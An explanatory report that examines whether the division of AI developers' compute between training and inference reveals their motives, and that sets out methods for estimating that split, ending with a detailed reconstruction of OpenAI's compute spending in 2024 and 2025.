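# Training and inference shares of the AI data-center buildout as evidence of motive

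## What are training and inference, and why might the split between them reveal a motive?

AI data centers are warehouses full of specialized chips, which companies that develop AI models use for two kinds of work. Training produces or improves a model. The chips process enormous quantities of text and other data and adjust billions of numbers inside the model, called parameters, until its predictions get better. Inference is running the model to get an answer. The parameters stay fixed during inference, and the model produces its output a word or part of a word at a time. Both kinds of work use compute, meaning computing capacity or computing work.

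In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, the economists Wachter and Wachter (2026) add up the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, the five firms behind most AI infrastructure. The total was $155 billion in 2022, when much of it still went to things like retail warehouses and ordinary cloud computing. It rose to $381 billion in 2025 and is forecast to reach about $755 billion in 2026. Some observers try to infer the motive for this spending from how developers divide their compute between training and inference. They take a large training share as a bet that bigger models will be far more capable, and a large inference share as a sign of ordinary customer demand.

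Suppose a tenant uses a chatbot to draft a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler. Before the chatbot's release, the developer's researchers trained many small models to find out which data and methods worked. They had an older model write practice letters for the new one to learn from, called synthetic data. They also trained a bigger candidate model, but dropped it because it was disappointing. Then they started the final training run, which produced the version the company released. All of this counts as research compute. The research organization Epoch AI describes the same steps, and its *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* puts the final run at well under half of research compute spending at each of the three companies it covers. After release comes serving, which is inference for outside users, paying or free. The developer pays for the research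 once per model, but it pays for serving every time a tenant asks for a letter.

When the older model wrote practice letters, the chips were doing inference, but the purpose was research. The same is true of much of reinforcement learning, a training method in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the graded results, and of the developer's own programmers using the chatbot to write code. All of this is internal inference. Arguments about the split usually compare research compute with serving, so internal inference done for research counts as research.

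### Who builds, who rents and who runs the models

The company that runs a model often owns neither the building nor the chips. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes one such arrangement at Lake Mariner, a project with 378 megawatts of power for computing equipment. TeraWulf, the site's developer, is constructing the buildings, and investors have lent $3.2 billion for the work. Fluidstack, a cloud company, rents the finished space for an initial ten years and supplies it to Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Google has promised to cover part of the lenders' losses if Fluidstack stops paying. A separate company, created only for this deal, is borrowing up to $34.5 billion to buy Google-designed chips called TPUs, which it leases to Anthropic for five years. The chip company Broadcom backs $30 billion of that debt.

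TeraWulf wants rent and the lenders want interest, so they only need to believe that the tenant or its guarantor will pay. The question of motive therefore applies mainly to Anthropic, whose long commitment makes the other contracts possible.

Other frontier developers, the companies that train models near the limit of current capability, sit inside groups that own their chips. Ownership does not settle who uses them, because Google rents much of its fleet to outside customers, and both Google and Meta need chips for things like choosing which posts and advertisements to show. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use, in a unit called the H100-equivalent:

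| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (millions of H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Who owns most of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Cloud companies |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Its parent, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Cloud companies |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Its parent, Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Its parent, SpaceX |

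### How analysts count capacity

An H100 is a data-center chip made by Nvidia. To express a fleet of other chips in H100-equivalents, analysts divide each chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations (a low-precision kind of arithmetic common in AI) by the H100's rate, then multiply by the number of chips. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) gives the example of Google's TPUv7, which is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Because the unit is based on rated speed, chips that sit idle between experiments count in full.

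Gigawatts measure electrical power. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI compares to the power used by about 1.5 million American homes. Some gigawatt figures cover a whole site, including cooling, while others, like the one in Epoch AI's model of annual data-center costs, cover only the computing equipment.

Dollar figures need the most care because some give the cost of building a gigawatt of capacity and others the cost of using it for a year. Investing.com's *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* (2025) reports that the broker Bernstein puts construction at about $35 billion per gigawatt, while Nvidia puts it at $50–60 billion. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, roughly estimated the cost of a year's use at $10–15 billion per gigawatt.

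Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into roughly 1.7 million H100-equivalents, or about 0.9 million per gigawatt. The ratio has risen from closer to half a million two years earlier because newer chips do more computing for the same power. Media reports put OpenAI's cloud bill for 2025 at $16 billion. Its capacity grew from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts that year, so the average was perhaps 1.25 gigawatts. That implies a cost of about $13 billion per gigawatt, which is within Amodei's range.

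### Two explanations for the buildout

The capability bet is the explanation that companies build data centers because they expect larger training efforts to yield much more capable AI. The investor David Cahn gave its simplest version in *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina* (2025), arguing that only AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work, could repay the investments then being discussed for the coming decade. He made a partial exception for Microsoft and Amazon, which seemed to be aiming at wider adoption of existing models. More recent support comes from the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", meaning AI that improves AI, and adds that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this.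 A company with that plan would have a reason to want compute even if it stopped gaining customers.

The commercial-demand explanation is that companies build to serve current and foreseeable customers of existing kinds of product. The best evidence for it is that demand has exceeded capacity. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported that Anthropic's paying customers ran into usage limits and outages in April 2026 because the company did not have enough servers. In the same month, Anthropic (2026) announced that its revenue was running at more than $30 billion a year, up from about $9 billion at the end of 2025, and that the number of business customers spending over $1 million a year had doubled to more than 1,000 in under two months. A firm in that position can order more chips without holding any view about AGI. The growth also makes Cahn's calculation out of date, since it used a figure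 of a little over $5 billion for Anthropic's annual revenue.

The buyers do not separate training from inference in their statements. Krishna Rao, Anthropic's finance chief, said the capacity bought in April would serve a fast-growing customer base "while also enabling Claude to define the frontier of AI development".

Total spending does not separate them either. Wachter and Wachter work backward from investment to expectations, a method economists call revealed preference: what a firm buys is evidence of what it thinks will pay. In their model a firm adds AI capital until the last dollar only just earns its cost, and the amount of capital it wants rises in proportion to the productivity of the AI sector. If a boom multiplies that productivity by e^ξ, desired capital changes like this:

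K_new / K_old = e^ξ × (Ω_new / Ω_old)^(1/(1−α))

K is the capital stock the firm wants, α is capital's share in production, and Ω is the extra value firms see in the chance of a further boom. The return that investors demand cancels out, so nobody has to guess it. To justify the investment projected through 2027, productivity in the sector has to rise by a factor of about 2.7. This is a substantial result about how much firms expect to earn, but the economic model has only one productivity term for the whole sector. The result is the same whether capital earns more because AI models improve or because many more people pay for existing ones. The split between training and inference seems to offer a way to distinguish these two explanations.

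### The argument from split to motive

The argument has three premises, the third resting on the other two:

1. Large training efforts pay off only if capability keeps rising.
2. Serving pays off from present customers.
3. A company's division of compute therefore shows what it expects.

The first assumes that a new model earns back its cost only by being much better than the last one. But developers may have more modest reasons to train. Amodei said on the podcast that a company which only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers, while one which only trained would have no revenue with which to raise money or buy the next year's compute. If so, every developer will do a good deal of both, and heavy training reveals little about motive. The premise then needs a benchmark for how much a company would train just to keep its customers.

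The second premise holds only if serving capacity is not part of the capability bet. But someone who expects extraordinary models presumably expects to run them. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, told Amodei that he would happily buy $5 trillion worth of compute to run what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Supporting the premise would require evidence that today's customers, using today's kinds of product, account for the serving share, as well as figures that separate serving from internal inference.

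The third premise makes the strongest assumptions about the company itself. Management has to choose the split deliberately, with enough freedom that it isn't dictated by a chip shortage or unexpected sales, and outsiders have to be able to measure the result. The premise must also explain changes over time. OpenAI, for instance, went from a mostly research split in 2024 to a roughly even one in 2025, which on this reading should reflect a change in what the company expected.

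### Present use and the reason for ordering

To judge motive, we need to know why companies ordered more chips, but most of the available evidence concerns how they used the chips they already had. Companies often order chips years before they can use them. Amodei put the delay at one or two years. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in just under two years. The capacity that Anthropic announced in April 2026 begins to arrive in 2027, and *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports further commitments of $125–150 billion for capacity that starts between 2028 and 2031.

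A company's business can change a lot between ordering a data center and using it. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building program in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, that revenue had passed $47 billion. If customers' requests fill those buildings, we still won't know why Anthropic ordered them, because most of that business did not exist at the time. Anthropic may have foreseen the growth, or it may have wanted the chips for research and then found a better-paying use for them. A contract can also change how a site is used. According to the SpaceX prospectus quoted in Willison (2026), SpaceX was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus II in May 2026 while also renting capacity there to Anthropic.

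Amodei's own account gives another reason the split may not reveal a developer's motive. He said a developer decides how much compute to buy and has a target for the split, but demand then determines the actual split. In his toy model, which uses invented round numbers, a company pays $100 billion a year for compute and plans to use half for training and half for inference. The inference half supports $150 billion of revenue, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If demand is lower than expected, the spare chips go to research, so the training share rises and the profit shrinks or disappears. An outsider looking only at the split would think the company had become more ambitious about capability, when its sales had fallen short.

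A company's reason for ordering computing capacity lies in its forecast of demand, and these forecasts go far beyond signed business. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic has committed at least $475 billion to future cloud computing, much of which it owes however little its customers use. Many of those customers can cut back or leave at short notice, and as of June 2026 customers had contracted for about $10.8 billion in services they had not yet received. Both explanations fit such a forecast. They differ in whether they assume that the expected customers will buy roughly the present kind of product or something that only a much more capable model could do.

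The amount of compute a company orders is also an imperfect guide to what it believes. Patel asked Amodei why he was not buying far more compute if he expected a "country of geniuses" within one to three years. Amodei replied that he was confident about the technology but much less sure how quickly revenue would follow. He said a company that committed to $1 trillion a year of compute and then took in $800 billion would go bankrupt, and that being a year early could be enough to bankrupt it.

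## How can outsiders estimate the split?

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute between training and inference, so outsiders estimate the split from evidence such as financial accounts, cloud bills, power capacity and chip sales. Some of this evidence shows only a company's total compute, and some shows only the compute used for training or for inference. Most published estimates therefore combine two or more methods.

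### Company accounts

The quickest method uses two lines of a company's income statement as proxies. Cost of revenue, the direct cost of delivering what customers buy, represents spending on inference, and research and development represents spending on training and related work.

serving share ≈ cost of revenue / (cost of revenue + research and development)

In *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*, the journalist Zitron published these lines from OpenAI's audited accounts. Cost of revenue in 2025 was $7.5 billion and research and development was $19.18 billion, so the formula gives a serving share of 28%.

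That is probably too low, because the research line also includes costs other than compute, especially researchers' pay. The accounts allow a partial correction because they list OpenAI's payments to Microsoft, its main cloud supplier that year, under each heading: $10.59 billion for research and development, $6.05 billion for cost of revenue, $0.53 billion for sales and marketing and $0.04 billion for administration. Cost of revenue is 35% of those payments, but not all of the payments are for compute. OpenAI also gives Microsoft about 20% of its revenue, which by usual accounting rules belongs in cost of revenue, according to *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). On revenue of $13.07 billion, that share is about $2.6 billion. If the $6.05 billion includes it, only about $3.4 billion was for compute.

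Free ChatGPT users further distort estimates of the split. Their requests run on the same kinds of chips as everyone else's, but a company can count the cost of serving them as a way of winning customers and record it under sales and marketing. Sevilla and colleagues think OpenAI does this. Press reports had put its marketing costs at $300 million for 2024, but a later report gave $2 billion for the first half of 2025 and called that nearly double the total for 2024. These figures are hard to reconcile unless the later report includes an extra cost, most likely inference for free users. Sevilla and colleagues estimate that this inference cost around $4 billion in 2025, compared with $4.5 billion for paying users. OpenAI's audited marketing expense for the year was $5.73 billion, which is large enough to include the cost of serving free users.

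The payments to Microsoft fit this explanation less well. Only $0.53 billion of them fell under marketing, so most of the free users' inference must have run on other companies' servers or been recorded under another heading, possibly research. OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development, but Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts all of OpenAI's research compute at roughly $8 billion. Either Epoch AI's figure is too low or the research line includes something else, possibly some inference. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimates free users' inference at about $2.9 billion and places it in cost of revenue instead.

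These choices change OpenAI's profit margin a great deal:

| Costs subtracted from revenue | Margin | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Running models for paying users only | about 70% | October 2025 |
| Cost of revenue in the audited accounts | 43% | 2025 |
| Costs behind the gross margin reported in the press | 33% | 2025 |

*OpenAI Is Getting More Efficient at Running Its AI, Internal Financials Show* (Muppidi) reports the 70%, and *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Missed Their Own Gross Margin Forecasts* (Muppidi) reports the 33%. Even the direction of change of the margin depends on the definition. The margin reported in the press fell from 40% in 2024 to 33% in 2025, so by that measure the cost of serving grew faster than revenue. The margin calculated from the audited lines rose from 28% to 43% over the same period, so by that measure the cost grew more slowly than revenue.

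The estimated split also depends on how the accounts treat free users. The $4.5 billion OpenAI spent on inference for paying users is 28% of its $16.3 billion cloud bill for 2025, but a gross margin of 33% implies inference costs of about $8.8 billion, or 54%. Anyone using accounts to estimate a split should therefore first find out where they record the cost of serving free users. The Information reports that some other AI startups enter part of their inference as marketing, which improves their gross margin and leaves their total loss unchanged.

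Timing causes a smaller error. For 2024, press reports gave OpenAI's compute costs as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research, with the research cost amortized (spread over several years' accounts). Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which implies that OpenAI spent $2 billion on research compute that year. Inference is then 26% of the total, or 23% with a three-year spread.

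Companies also differ in whose computing they count. When a business uses OpenAI's models through Microsoft's cloud, Microsoft pays for the computing, so OpenAI's bill doesn't include it. When a business uses Claude through Amazon or Google, Anthropic pays for the computing and counts all the revenue. According to Epoch AI, the choice of whether to include computing paid for by a cloud partner can change its estimate of a developer's compute by 10–25%. All of the difference is in inference, so it affects the split as well as the total.

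Accounts are least useful when they combine many kinds of spending. Alphabet, Google's parent, reported $16.76 billion in 2025 for "Alphabet-level activities", which are mostly shared AI research but also include items such as philanthropy and legal costs. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $8.945 billion for "compute and infrastructure" in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That label does not show how much of the money went on serving.

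### Cloud bills and electrical power

Financial accounts give shares of spending, but not how much computing the money bought. Epoch AI estimates that amount for OpenAI in two separate ways, one based on electrical power and the other on the cloud bill.

The power-based estimate starts from OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI allows for rounding and error in that figure. It also gives a 10% chance that the figure covers whole sites rather than just the computing equipment, in which case it divides the figure by 1.1 to 1.7 to get the equipment's power. The resulting estimate for the equipment is about 1,950 megawatts, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291.

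The next step is to convert megawatts into chips. OpenAI mostly uses Nvidia chips on long contracts, so Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia had sold half a quarter to two quarters earlier, to allow time for installation. An H100 takes about 1,450 watts, including its share of the server and other equipment. The newer GB200 takes about 2,090 watts but does 2.53 times as much computing. A megawatt can run about 690 H100s, or enough GB200s to equal about 1,210 H100s. This conversion gives the earlier figure of 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. If installation took longer than Epoch AI assumes, OpenAI had fewer of the newer chips at the end of the year and got less compute from the same power.

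For the other route, the formula is:

H100-equivalents = yearly rate of spending / (price per H100-equivalent-hour × 8,760)

OpenAI's cloud bill was $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. These bills cover whole years, but estimating how many chips OpenAI had in December 2025 requires its rate of spending at that time. If spending grew steadily, it had reached about $24 billion a year by the end of 2025. At that rate, and with 8,760 hours in a year, Epoch AI's estimate of 1.64 million H100-equivalents corresponds to a price of about $1.70 an hour for each. The estimate's 90% interval, 1.14 to 2.41 million, is wider than the one from power because both the path of spending and the price are uncertain.

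The two estimates for the end of 2025 differ by 6%, which is reassuring because one depends on prices and the other on chip specifications. For the end of 2024, the gap is wider. The estimate from power is 384,000 and the estimate from spending is 506,000, about a third more, though their intervals overlap. Epoch AI prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed its capacity for those exact dates.

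Power figures can also mislead if a site's capacity is confused with the electricity it uses. *Empirically-Calibrated H100 Node Power Models for Reducing Uncertainty* (Newkirk, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) combined measurements from Brookhaven National Laboratory with public benchmark data on servers holding eight H100s. The manufacturer rates such a server at 10.2 kilowatts, but even demanding training work drew no more than 76% of that on average. Estimates that assumed the full rating were wrong by 27–37%. Epoch AI's figure of 1,275 watts of server power per H100 is an eighth of the full rating, which is appropriate if OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts means capacity. If it means electricity used, the 1.9 gigawatts would imply roughly a third more chips.

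Neither method shows what the chips were used for. Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's research compute at roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents by multiplying the company's total compute by research's share of compute spending, about half. This assumes that a dollar buys as much computing for research as for serving. Any mistakes in the accounts, including any in how they treat free users, also carry over into the estimate.

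### The cost of a training run

It is also possible to estimate part of the research side directly, by working out what it cost to train particular models. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, use this formula:

cost = operations / (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The operations are the individual additions and multiplications in the training run. Peak speed is how many operations a chip can do per second, according to its specification, and 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilization is the fraction of peak speed that goes into the model's own arithmetic. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

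If nobody has published the number of operations used to train a model, analysts commonly estimate it as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. If the model uses only some of its parameters for each token, analysts count only those, called active parameters. For example, training a model with 100 billion active parameters on about 17 trillion tokens takes about 10^25 operations.

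Denain and Wu use the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China. Its peak speed is 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second at 16-bit precision. At 25% utilization, one chip does about 8.9 × 10^17 operations in an hour, so the run takes 11.2 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, the run costs about $22 million.

The answer moves a long way with the assumptions. Denain and Wu take a price of $1.50 to $3 an hour. For pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text, they put utilization at 15–35%. It is lower for reinforcement learning, where the model spends much of its time producing answers. Their main text gives 5–20% for this and their appendix 1–10%. For the same 10^25 operations, the results are:

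| Type of training | Utilization | Lowest cost | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 15–35% | $12 million | $56 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text | 5–20% | $21 million | $169 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix | 1–10% | $42 million | $843 million |

The extremes exaggerate the likely error somewhat, because each combines an unusual price with an unusual utilization. Denain and Wu instead draw 50,000 random combinations and report the spread. In each draw they apply the same price and utilization to every model, because they reason that both mostly reflect market conditions at the time. Errors in price and utilization therefore don't cancel out when they add up the estimates for a company's models.

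The number of operations may be even less certain than the price. Epoch AI uses a range of 10^24 to 10^26 for OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo, a factor of a hundred. For GPT-4.5, it estimates the cost from chips and time instead of operations, because it knows more about the chips. Satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona and other evidence suggest 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, running for 90 to 165 days. At $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, that comes to between $130 million and $1.2 billion. This method needs no assumption about utilization, because the cloud company charges for idle hours too.

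This method covers only the training runs that outsiders know about. It leaves out the rest of research compute, so the result is a minimum. Turning it into a share also requires a figure for total compute from another source.

### Serving compute from token counts

A similar calculation works for serving. To process one token, a model multiplies each active parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. (Training takes about six because the chips also have to work out how to adjust each parameter.)

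operations = 2 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose a company serves the same model, with 100 billion active parameters, and users send and receive 10 trillion tokens a day. That takes 2 × 10^24 operations a day. An H100 peaks at 1.979 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second, so at 10% utilization it does about 1.7 × 10^19 operations a day, and the company needs about 117,000 H100s. In five days, serving would use as many operations as the 10^25-operation training run.

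But a real company might not disclose any of these numbers. The estimate of 117,000 chips falls to 35,000 if the model has 30 billion active parameters and rises to 351,000 if it has 300 billion. Halving utilization doubles the estimate. Caching lowers it, because when a user adds a question to a long conversation, the system can reuse most of its earlier work on that conversation. If 80% of the tokens come from such a cache, 117,000 chips falls to about 23,000. With all three unknown, and utilization anywhere from 5% to 20%, the range is about 3,500 to 702,000 chips.

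Some errors predictably make the estimate too low. The rule leaves out the work of relating each token to all the earlier ones, which becomes substantial for very long documents. A company also needs enough chips for its busiest hour, so a calculation from average daily use gives too small a fleet unless the utilization figure accounts for quiet periods.

A token total may also include internal inference, which would make serving look larger than it is. Token counts are therefore most useful for checking other estimates. If a company's announced traffic would require ten times as many chips as its accounts suggest it uses for serving, at least one of the assumptions is badly wrong.

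### Chip sales and suppliers' statements

For developers inside larger groups, there may be no cloud bill to start from. Epoch AI instead estimates how many chips the group owns and then what share of them its AI lab uses:

lab's compute = chips owned × share in operation × lab's share

Epoch AI estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with an interval of 4.3 to 5.9 million, and that 69% were in operation. Google DeepMind's share is harder to estimate. Alphabet's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute served its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models used 35% of that half and that DeepMind used 57% of the other half, which makes 46% overall. The interval is 32–67%, so the uncertainty comes mostly from how Google divides its compute and much less from the number of chips. For Meta, Epoch AI puts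 the AI lab's share of the company's own chips at 33–81% and calls its reasoning "vibe-sy".

The estimates of DeepMind's total compute and its training compute could both be reasonable, but combining them doesn't give a useful estimate of the lab's own split. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training took roughly 40% of all Google's compute. If DeepMind used 46% of Google's compute in total, training was 87% of the lab's compute. If it used 67%, training was 60%. At the low end of the interval, 32%, the training share would be 125%, which is impossible.

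Suppliers sometimes estimate how customers use their chips. In February 2024, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors that about 40% of the company's data-center revenue over the previous year had been for inference. On the same call, its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the estimate was probably too low and spoke about recommender systems, which choose content such as posts and advertisements. In August 2024 the company raised its estimate to more than 40%. These figures are now mainly of historical interest. They covered one year's sales, while many of the chips in use were older, and they included all kinds of customer, so a social network choosing advertisements counted as inference, as a chatbot did. Nvidia also sells many of its chips through server makers and cloud companies, so it cannot directly observe what each chip does, and a customer can change the use at any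 time.

Nvidia later stated in its annual report that "one AI research and deployment company" accounted for a meaningful amount of its revenue in the year to January 2026 by renting from Nvidia's customers. Epoch AI is almost certain that this is OpenAI, which describes itself in those words. The statement helps confirm that OpenAI is a very large user of Nvidia chips, but it doesn't help estimate the split between training and inference.

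### How the choice of unit changes the answer

Even an outsider with perfect information could calculate several different splits for the same company. Suppose a company does research on 100,000 H100s at 25% utilization and serves users from 50,000 GB200s at 10% utilization. This example uses the power figures given above and hourly prices of $1.30 for an H100 and $3.30 for a GB200, from an August 2025 SemiAnalysis survey.

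| Unit | Research | Serving | Research share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical chips | 100,000 | 50,000 | 67% |
| Operations performed (relative) | 25,000 | 12,650 | 66% |
| Power | 145 MW | 105 MW | 58% |
| H100-equivalents | 100,000 | 126,500 | 44% |
| Rental cost per hour | $130,000 | $165,000 | 44% |

The company puts two-thirds of its compute into research if we count chips, but it spends more money on serving. If it used its research chips for serving and its serving chips for research, these differences would mostly reverse.

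Comparisons between real companies have the same problem. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 74% as much power as OpenAI, though that figure relies on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. Its computing capacity in H100-equivalents was 68% of OpenAI's, since many of its chips were Amazon's Trainium2, which does less computing per watt than Nvidia's newest chips. Yet its cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have added much of its capacity late in the year or paid less for its chips, or that the figures use different accounting. Splits are most often given in dollars because company accounts are in dollars. H100-equivalents are a better measure of how much computing a company devotes to new models, but few sources give them separately for research and serving.

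| Method | What it can establish | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Company accounts | Shares of spending by accounting category | Large if free users' inference is outside cost of revenue: 28% or 54% serving for OpenAI in 2025 |
| Cloud bill and chip prices | Total compute, but not the split | About −30% to +50% |
| Electrical power | Total compute, but not the split | About −30% to +25%, and more if capacity is confused with use |
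| Cost of known training runs | A minimum for research compute | Four- to fivefold for pre-training and eight- to twentyfold for reinforcement learning, before uncertainty about operations |
| Token counts | A rough check on serving compute | Tenfold or more if the model's size is unknown |
| Chip sales and ownership | A group's total compute, and roughly how much its AI lab uses | About 15–20% for the group; a factor of two for the lab's share |
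| Suppliers' statements | A rough split of one supplier's sales in one period | Unknown, since outsiders cannot check the estimate |

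## How has OpenAI divided its compute since 2024?

OpenAI spent nearly three-quarters of its compute budget on research in 2024 and about half in 2025. The budget grew so quickly that research compute still roughly tripled. Its plan for 2026, as reported early in the year, would return research to about 70% of the budget.

### 2024: about $5 billion for research and $2 billion for inference

The press figures for 2024 come from documents that OpenAI shared with investors that September. The Information and the New York Times reported $3 billion for training and $1.8 billion for inference. Epoch AI doubled the $1 billion charge for research to account for the cost being spread over two years. Outsiders don't know where OpenAI draws the line between training and research, so Epoch AI adds the two, which gives $5 billion for research compute in the broad sense, or 74% of a total of $6.8 billion.

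The doubling probably overstates 2024 spending slightly. If costs are spread over two years, the charge for 2024 would also include half of what OpenAI spent in 2023, so OpenAI would have spent less than $2 billion in 2024. This has little effect on the split, because research would still be 69% of the total with no adjustment.

The investor documents also relied on a projection for the last quarter of 2024. The 2024 figures can be checked against the audited accounts that Zitron published in 2026, which cover 2024 and 2025. Cost of revenue in 2024 was $2.65 billion, on revenue of $3.7 billion. Microsoft's share of that revenue, at about 20%, would be $0.74 billion. Subtracting this from the cost of revenue leaves $1.9 billion, close to the reported $1.8 billion for inference. Research and development cost $7.81 billion. Subtracting $5 billion for compute leaves $2.8 billion for salaries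 and other expenses.

The $1.8 billion may exclude inference for free users. The audited marketing expense for 2024 was $1.11 billion, about $0.8 billion more than early press reports gave. If the whole difference was free users' inference recorded as marketing, research was 66% of compute spending. But Muppidi (2026) reports in *Why OpenAI, Anthropic Are Missing Their Own Margin Forecasts* that inference costs quadrupled to $8.4 billion in 2025, which implies about $2.1 billion for 2024 and a research share of 70%. These estimates all put research at about two-thirds to three-quarters of compute spending.

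### 2025: an even split of a much larger total

OpenAI's cloud bill rose to $16.3 billion in 2025. Subtracting Muppidi's figure of $8.4 billion for inference leaves $7.9 billion for research, which fits Epoch AI's description of the 2025 split as roughly even.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud spending | $6.8 billion | $16.3 billion | 2.4 times |
| Spending on inference | $1.8 billion | $8.4 billion | 4.7 times |
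| Spending on research compute | $5.0 billion | $7.9 billion | 1.6 times |
| Research share of spending | 74% | 48% | |
| Power capacity at year-end | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW | 3.2 times |
| Research compute at year-end (H100-equivalents) | 280,000 | 840,000 | 3.0 times |

The last row is the research share of each year's spending multiplied by Epoch AI's estimate of OpenAI's total compute at the end of that year. Research compute grew faster than research spending because newer chips do more computing per dollar and because the year-end figures include capacity that OpenAI had paid for during only part of the year.

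The calculation applies research's average share for the whole year to the chips in use in December, so 840,000 is too high if that share was still falling at the end of 2025. But OpenAI would still have had more research compute than a year earlier unless the share had dropped to 16% or less.

OpenAI spent $9.5 billion more on compute in 2025 than in 2024, and about 70% of the increase went to inference, a much less even split than that of total spending. Only about 5% of its 910 million weekly users were paying customers, according to Muppidi, and the rest accounted for $3.9 billion of the inference cost. OpenAI also released products that take more computing per request, including the video generator Sora and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

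OpenAI spent more on inference in 2025 than the $6.6 billion it had forecast that summer. It later told potential investors that demand had exceeded its expectations and that it had to buy more expensive access to servers. Cloud companies usually charge more for chips rented at short notice than for chips reserved in advance. If research ran mostly on reserved chips, a dollar bought more computing for research than for inference, and research's share of the actual computing was somewhat above 48%.

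### The audited accounts

Zitron's figures come from audited documents that the Financial Times independently verified. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of about $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. If research and development is counted as research compute and cost of revenue as inference, research would be 75% of the total in 2024 and 72% in 2025. Taken at face value, the accounts support the 2024 split but contradict the even split for 2025.

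The 2025 figures can be made to fit if free users' inference is somewhere other than cost of revenue:

| Line in the 2025 accounts | Amount | Compute it may contain | Left for everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of revenue | $7.5 billion | $4.5 billion, paying users' inference | $3.0 billion, including about $2.6 billion for Microsoft's share of revenue |
| Sales and marketing | $5.73 billion | $3.9 billion, free users' inference | $1.8 billion |
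| Research and development | $19.18 billion | $7.9 billion, research compute | $11.3 billion |

The first two rows are plausible. The third is harder to accept because research costs other than compute would have had to quadruple in a year, from $2.8 billion to $11.3 billion. The $10.59 billion of research spending that went to Microsoft also counts against it. Cape Fear Advisors, in *OpenAI, adding it up*, calculates that this was 55% of the research and development line, so OpenAI may also have paid to run research on other companies' chips.

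Some of that $10.59 billion may have covered free users' inference, which would be consistent with a roughly even split. If all of it bought research compute, research was 65% of the $16.3 billion cloud bill, leaving only $5.7 billion for inference, well short of the $8.4 billion in OpenAI's own figures. Adding the $10.59 billion to the $8.4 billion gives a research share of 56%, but the total of $19 billion is more than the reported cloud bill. A roughly even split is still the best estimate for compute that OpenAI paid for, but the research share is more likely to be above half than far below it.

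### Inference on Microsoft's account

OpenAI's cloud bill excludes the compute that Microsoft pays for when it runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, through its Azure cloud and products such as Copilot. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI's gigawatt figures probably exclude it too. Epoch's high estimate is that this inference uses about a quarter as much compute as OpenAI's own fleet.

If OpenAI's own fleet is 100 units, with 50 for research, adding 25 units of hosted inference raises the total to 125 and lowers research's share to 40%. An earlier estimate by Epoch AI, from May 2026, treated hosted inference as likely equal to a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet, with half as the upper bound. At the upper bound, research's share would be 33%.

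The audited accounts suggest a smaller adjustment. OpenAI received $303 million from Microsoft in 2025, and before 2026 it recorded 20% of the revenue from Microsoft-hosted products as its own. If all $303 million came from that arrangement, the products brought in about $1.5 billion. OpenAI spent about 34 cents per dollar of its revenue on inference for paying users. At the same rate, the hosted products would need about $0.5 billion of computing, or 3% of OpenAI's cloud bill. This estimate could be far too low if Microsoft runs the models in free or bundled products that bring in little revenue of their own, but it makes a quarter look like an upper limit.

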